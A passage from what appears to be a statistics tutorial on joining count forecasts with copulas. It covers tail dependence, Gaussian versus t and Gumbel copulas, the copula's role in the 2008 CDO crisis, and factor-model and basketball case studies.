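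That measurement needs a long record. If a forecaster assumes independence in the running example when the count correlation is really 0.5, totals will exceed the stated 95% quantile about 11% of the time. Two years contain about 25 separate four-week totals, so the forecaster should expect two or three exceedances instead of one. But there is about a 22% chance of seeing at most one, which would look like a well-calibrated forecast. The CRPS of the total makes better use of a short record because it depends on every outcome, not only the extreme ones.

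## What the Gaussian form assumes about joint extremes

The correlation matrix R describes dependence between pairs of weeks, but the distribution of a total depends on all the weeks jointly. Once the forecaster has chosen R, the Gaussian form determines any remaining dependence among three or more weeks.

### Three counts with the same correlations

Suppose each of three counts is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and each pair is 1 together with probability 1/3. This is the earlier two-count example with a third count added, and every count correlation is again 1/3. Let t be the probability that all three counts are 1. The other probabilities follow by subtraction:

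- Two particular counts are 1 and the third is 0: 1/3 − t.
- One particular count is 1 and the others are 0: 1/2 − 2(1/3 − t) − t = t − 1/6.
- All three are 0: 1/2 − t.

None of these can be negative, so t must lie between 1/6 and 1/3, and every value in that range gives a valid joint distribution.

| Chance that all three are 1 | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (lowest) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
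| 1/4 (Gaussian copula) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 (highest) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |

The total has mean 1.5 and variance 1.25 in every row, because the mean and variance of a sum depend only on the marginal and pairwise distributions. But the probability of a total of 3 doubles from the first row to the last.

The Gaussian copula matches these pairs when the latent correlation is 0.5. We can then write each latent normal as √0.5 X + √0.5 Wᵢ, where X is shared and the Wᵢ are independent. Count i is 1 when this sum is positive, which has probability Φ(X) given X. Since Φ(X) is uniform, the three counts behave like three tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance of two heads in two tosses is the average of p², which is 1/3 as required. The chance of three heads in three tosses is the average of p³, which is 1/4.

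With four yes/no counts, the joint distribution has 15 free probabilities. The marginals fix four of them, the pairwise probabilities fix six more, and the copula determines the remaining five. When counts can take more values, the copula determines many more probabilities.

### Joint highs and joint lows

The value of 1/4 also follows from symmetry. If the latent normals all change sign, their joint distribution stays the same, so a Gaussian copula makes joint highs exactly as likely as joint lows of the same rarity. In the three-count example, all ones must be as likely as all zeros, so t = 1/2 − t and t = 1/4.

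In the running example, an empty week has probability 11.1% and a week with nine or more events has probability 10.4%. With a latent correlation of 0.5, the probability that two weeks are both empty is 3.8%, and the probability that both have nine or more events is 3.4%. These joint probabilities differ only because the weekly probabilities differ slightly. The skewed marginals change how many events count as a high week, but not how strongly high weeks are associated.

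Many processes are less symmetric than this. An outbreak can raise the counts for several weeks, and there may be no event that lowers them all by a comparable amount. If a shop might close for repairs, several empty weeks in a row are much more likely than several exceptionally busy ones. The marginals should include such an event if the forecaster knows about it in advance. Otherwise the dependence model should capture it, but a Gaussian copula cannot represent the asymmetry.

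### Tail dependence

Suppose the first week is exceptionally busy. Tail dependence is the chance that the second week is too, in the limit as "exceptionally" becomes more and more extreme. For two continuous variables X and Y with distribution functions F and G, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, define the upper version as

λ = lim P(Y > G⁻¹(q) | X > F⁻¹(q)) as q approaches 1.

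For a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, λ is zero. If Z₁ equals a high level z, then Z₂ has mean ρz and standard deviation √(1−ρ²), so

P(Z₂ > z | Z₁ = z) = 1 − Φ(z √((1−ρ)/(1+ρ))).

When the first variable equals z, the second falls short of z by (1−ρ)z on average. This gap grows with z while the standard deviation stays the same, so the probability that the second variable also exceeds z goes to zero. Donnelly and Embrechts credit the first proof to Sibuya in 1960. By symmetry, the lower tail has the same limit.

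Tail dependence is a property of the copula and does not depend on the marginals. For counts with no upper bound, such as the weekly counts in the running example, the same limit applies as the threshold rises. The limit does not apply to yes/no counts, because their threshold cannot keep rising.

Joining the rates with a Gaussian copula weakens the dependence in the tails further. In the running example, there is no tail dependence even when both weeks share a single rate. Twenty events in the first week raise the expected count in the second to only (2 + 20)/1.5, or 14.7, and the gap between the first count and the expected second count widens as the first count grows.

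With a latent correlation of 0.5, two weeks with at least ten events each are 3.8 times as likely as they would be under independence, and two weeks with at least 20 events each are about 32 times as likely. The ratio grows because the conditional probability of one extreme week given the other goes to zero more slowly than the probability of a single extreme week does. RiskLab, a research group at ETH Zurich, summarizes Sibuya's result in its slides by saying that extreme events occur fairly independently far enough into the tails, which is misleading for a forecaster who cares about joint probabilities.

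### Copulas with stronger joint tails

The t copula changes one step of the simulation. After drawing the latent normals for a path, the forecaster draws one more number W from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom and divides every latent normal by √(W/ν). The distribution function of the t distribution then replaces Φ. A small W makes all the latent values on the path larger in size, so extremes tend to occur together. The marginals stay exact for the same reason as before, and the tail dependence is

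λ = 2 T(−√((ν+1)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ))),

where T is the t distribution function with ν+1 degrees of freedom. For ρ = 0.5, this is 0.25 with four degrees of freedom and 0.08 with ten.

The Gumbel copula strengthens only the upper tail. For two variables it is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)),

with tail dependence 2 − 2^(1/θ). The table applies all three copulas to two weeks of the running example. They have the same Kendall's tau of 1/3, which requires a latent correlation of 0.5 for the Gaussian and t copulas and θ = 1.5 for the Gumbel.

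| Events in a week | Chance in one week | Chance in week 2 if week 1 has that many: Gaussian | t, 4 degrees of freedom | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 35% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| 10 or more | 7.5% | 29% | 36% | 45% |
| 15 or more | 1.4% | 15% | 29% | 42% |
| 20 or more | 0.23% | 7% | 27% | 41% |

The choice of copula hardly matters for moderately busy weeks, but it matters well before the limit. Donnelly and Embrechts make the same point with 5,000 simulated pairs of standard normal variables, comparing a Gaussian copula with a Gumbel copula at a linear correlation of about 0.7. Both variables exceeded 2 in 43 pairs with the Gaussian copula and 70 with the Gumbel. Both exceeded 3 in one pair with the Gaussian and five with the Gumbel.

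Forecasters can rarely tell from past forecasts which copula is right. Out of 50 independent pairs of weeks, the expected number in which both weeks have ten or more events is 1.1 under the Gaussian copula and 1.7 under the Gumbel. Forecasters therefore have to choose mostly by what they know about the process.

Changing the tail dependence does not always change the quantile that the forecaster needs by much. The earlier forecast that is comonotone with probability one half, and independent otherwise, has a tail dependence of 1/2, but its 95% quantile for the four-week total is one event below the gamma approximation. But it makes four weeks with no events about four times as likely as under a Gaussian copula with the same count correlations.

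Software for count forecasts already includes the t copula. Lavine and colleagues allow it in their construction, and the R package by Nguyen fits it to single count series. The user sets the degrees of freedom in that package, and the default of ten gives fairly weak tail dependence. The t copula is also symmetric, so it gives 1/4 in the three-count example, like the Gaussian. Under the t copula, counts with a latent correlation of zero are still dependent because they share W.

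### Loan defaults and the 2008 crisis

The best-known use of the Gaussian copula was to model the number of defaults in a pool of loans or bonds, which is a count of dependent events. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, started with a separate distribution for the time until each borrower defaults, usually derived from market prices. Li proposed joining these marginals with a copula, and simulated from it using the quantile transform, applied to default times instead of counts. Li used the correlations between companies' asset values as the latent correlations, and warned that the default times themselves are much less correlated.

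One of Li's examples is a contract that pays one dollar at the first default among five companies, if it happens within two years. With a default rate of 10% a year for each company and an interest rate of 10%, the contract is worth $0.58 if the companies are independent and $0.16 if they are perfectly correlated. Positive dependence makes at least one default less likely, just as it makes at least one very busy week less likely.

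Banks applied the model to collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. These securities pass on the payments from a pool of loans and divide the losses into layers called tranches. The riskiest tranche absorbs the first defaults, and the senior tranche typically loses money only after about 20% of the pool has defaulted. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, users often gave every pair of borrowers the same latent correlation. By the end of 2004, the three main rating agencies had adopted the model.

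After the crisis, Salmon (2009) described Li's formula as the one that killed Wall Street in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, and wrote that users had largely ignored warnings about it. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) used the phrase as the title of their study, *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, which drew on 114 interviews to examine how the finance industry developed and used these models. Donnelly and Embrechts reject the idea that mathematics caused the crisis, but they agree that the model was too simple for its task. Embrechts had described the missing tail dependence in a talk in March 1999, and discussed copulas with Li during the coffee break.

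#### The formula and its inputs

Some of the faults were in the formula itself, which made clusters of defaults too rare. Also, no single correlation matched the market prices of different tranches, even though they all depended on the same pool. In May 2005, after rating agencies downgraded Ford and General Motors, investors who had used the model to offset one tranche with another lost money on both positions. Conflicting correlations are a warning in count forecasts too. If the spread of past totals implies one latent correlation and the frequency of months in which every count was zero clearly implies another, either the copula or the marginals are wrong.

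Other faults were in the inputs. Donnelly and Embrechts name inadequate modelling and stress-testing of the US housing market as a major contributor to the crisis, since many people believed that house prices could only rise. Lending standards fell when banks no longer kept the risk of the loans they made. Default probabilities that were too low would have produced bad forecasts with any copula.

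A simple calculation puts the two kinds of error on the same scale. For a very large pool with default probability p and latent correlation ρ between every pair of borrowers, the Gaussian copula gives the chance that more than a share x of the pool defaults as

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ).

The table uses illustrative values and sets x to 20%.

| Assumptions | Chance that more than 20% default |
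|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, p = 2%, ρ = 0.2 | 0.18% |
| Same, but p = 5% | 2.3% |
| Same as the first row, but ρ = 0.4 | 1.3% |
| Same as the first row, but a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom | 2.1% |

Changing the copula raises the risk about as much as raising the default probability from 2% to 5%. Critics were therefore right that the Gaussian form could badly understate the risk to senior tranches, but a better copula with the same optimistic inputs could have understated it just as badly. Donnelly and Embrechts recommend using several models together, including some with tail dependence. They think testing CDO prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula would have deterred many buyers.

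### Vines and common factors

A vine copula builds the joint distribution from two-variable copulas. For four weeks in order, the forecaster chooses a copula for each neighbouring pair, then one for weeks 1 and 3 given week 2 and one for weeks 2 and 4 given week 3, and then one for weeks 1 and 4 given weeks 2 and 3. The six copulas can come from different families, such as Gumbel for neighbouring weeks and Gaussian for the rest. In the three-count example, the pairwise distributions allow the chance that the first and third counts are both 1, given that the second is 1, to be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. The last copula in the vine controls this chance.

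If all six copulas are Gaussian, together they form an ordinary Gaussian copula. Its parameters are then partial correlations, which measure the dependence left between two weeks after accounting for the weeks between them. Any values between −1 and 1 give a valid R, whereas solving for each pair separately can give an invalid one. Allowing other families adds flexibility, but 13 weeks need 78 copulas, each with a family to choose as well as a parameter, unless the forecaster assumes that distant weeks are independent given the weeks between them.

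Common-factor models instead explain the dependence through an unobserved variable, such as the state of the economy, that changes the chance of every event. The events are independent once the variable's value is known, so its distribution determines how often many events occur together. In the three-count example, a shared chance of being one that equals 2/3 with probability 3/4, and 0 otherwise, matches the joint distribution of every pair but lowers the probability of three ones from 1/4 to 2/9.

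*Temporal Coarse-Graining of Multi-Sector Default Count Data Generates Posterior-Implied Copulas* (Mori and Hisakado, 2026) uses factors to forecast totals over time. Its data are monthly corporate defaults in 13 sectors from January 1981 to September 2021. Each month's count is binomial, with a default probability that depends on one or two factors that follow first-order autoregressions. The estimated coefficients are about 0.95, so a shock halves in about 14 months. To forecast a year, the model simulates monthly default probabilities p₁ to p₁₂ for each sector, combines them into an annual probability 1 − (1−p₁)…(1−p₁₂), and draws the number of defaults.

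The first factor raises defaults in most sectors together, and the second shifts them between sectors. The second factor distinguishes the stress around 2001, which was relatively worse in telecoms, from that around 2009, which was relatively worse in real estate and finance. A forecaster can use such factors to ask what would happen in a particular kind of recession, which is not easy with a correlation matrix alone.

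The table shows their results for total defaults over the next 12 months, with 120 months of data for fitting each factor model.

| Model | CRPS | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant default rates, beta-binomial counts | 32.0 | 50% |
| One factor | 20.7 | 80% |
| Two factors | 21.2 | 80% |

The beta-binomial model allows extra variance within each sector, and Mori and Hisakado chose its fitting period after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage. With 240 months of fitting data, the 90% intervals of the one-factor and two-factor models contained 75% and 90% of outcomes, but the remaining data cover only about 20 separate years. Mori and Hisakado also report a plain binomial model whose intervals contained no outcomes. Its standard deviation of 2.4 looks like a scaling error, because about 60 defaults a year would give a binomial standard deviation of nearly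 8.

This is good evidence that persistent shared factors improve forecasts of annual total counts, but it does not show that they beat a Gaussian copula. The comparison models used constant rates, so part of the gain comes from knowing the current state of the economy. The factor models also contain a Gaussian copula because, given the parameters, the monthly default probabilities are increasing functions of jointly normal variables. This is the construction that joins rates, with R derived from the factors.

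### A test on basketball statistics

Watts (2026), in *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics*, compared a Gaussian copula with independence on the small counts of points, rebounds and assists that a basketball player records in one game. These counts tend to rise together because a player who spends longer on the court has more chances at all three. The data cover 207 players and about 22,000 player-games. Before each game, Watts refitted the model to at least 20 of that player's earlier games, using all those available, and then forecast whether all three counts would reach chosen quartiles of the player's own record.

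Watts scored the forecasts with log loss, the negative of the log score, so lower is better. The third method in the table uses the share of the player's past games in which all three counts reached their thresholds, with a small correction to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1.

| Threshold for all three counts | Gaussian copula | Past frequency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.652 |
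| Median | 0.578 | 0.580 | 0.592 |
| Upper quartile | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.269 |

The copula's advantage over independence grows to about 7% when all three thresholds are high, where independence gives probabilities that are too low. Its advantage over past frequencies is under 1%, but it can forecast combinations that a player has never produced. Watts also tried Gumbel and vine copulas and found no clear improvement.

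Watts argues that the criticism of Gaussian copulas in finance matters little here, because each forecast is for a yes/no event and misjudging an outlier brings no extreme, lopsided loss. That is reasonable for the score used in the study. For two statistics with a latent correlation of 0.3, the chance that both reach their upper quartile is 9.5% under a Gaussian copula and 10.5% under a Gumbel with the same Kendall's tau. If the Gumbel were correct, using the Gaussian would raise average log loss by only about 0.0005, less than half the smallest statistically significant difference in the study. That other copulas did no better is therefore weak evidence that the Gaussian tail is right.

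The argument is less convincing for the bets that motivate the study. A winning bet on a rare combination pays many times the stake, so even a yes/no event can have a very unequal payoff. Watts cites an estimate that bookmakers keep 19.2% of the money staked on combined bets. A bookmaker who prices bets to keep that share would lose all of it if the true probability were 24% higher than the forecast. In the running example, the Gumbel copula makes two weeks with ten or more events 56% more likely than the Gaussian does.
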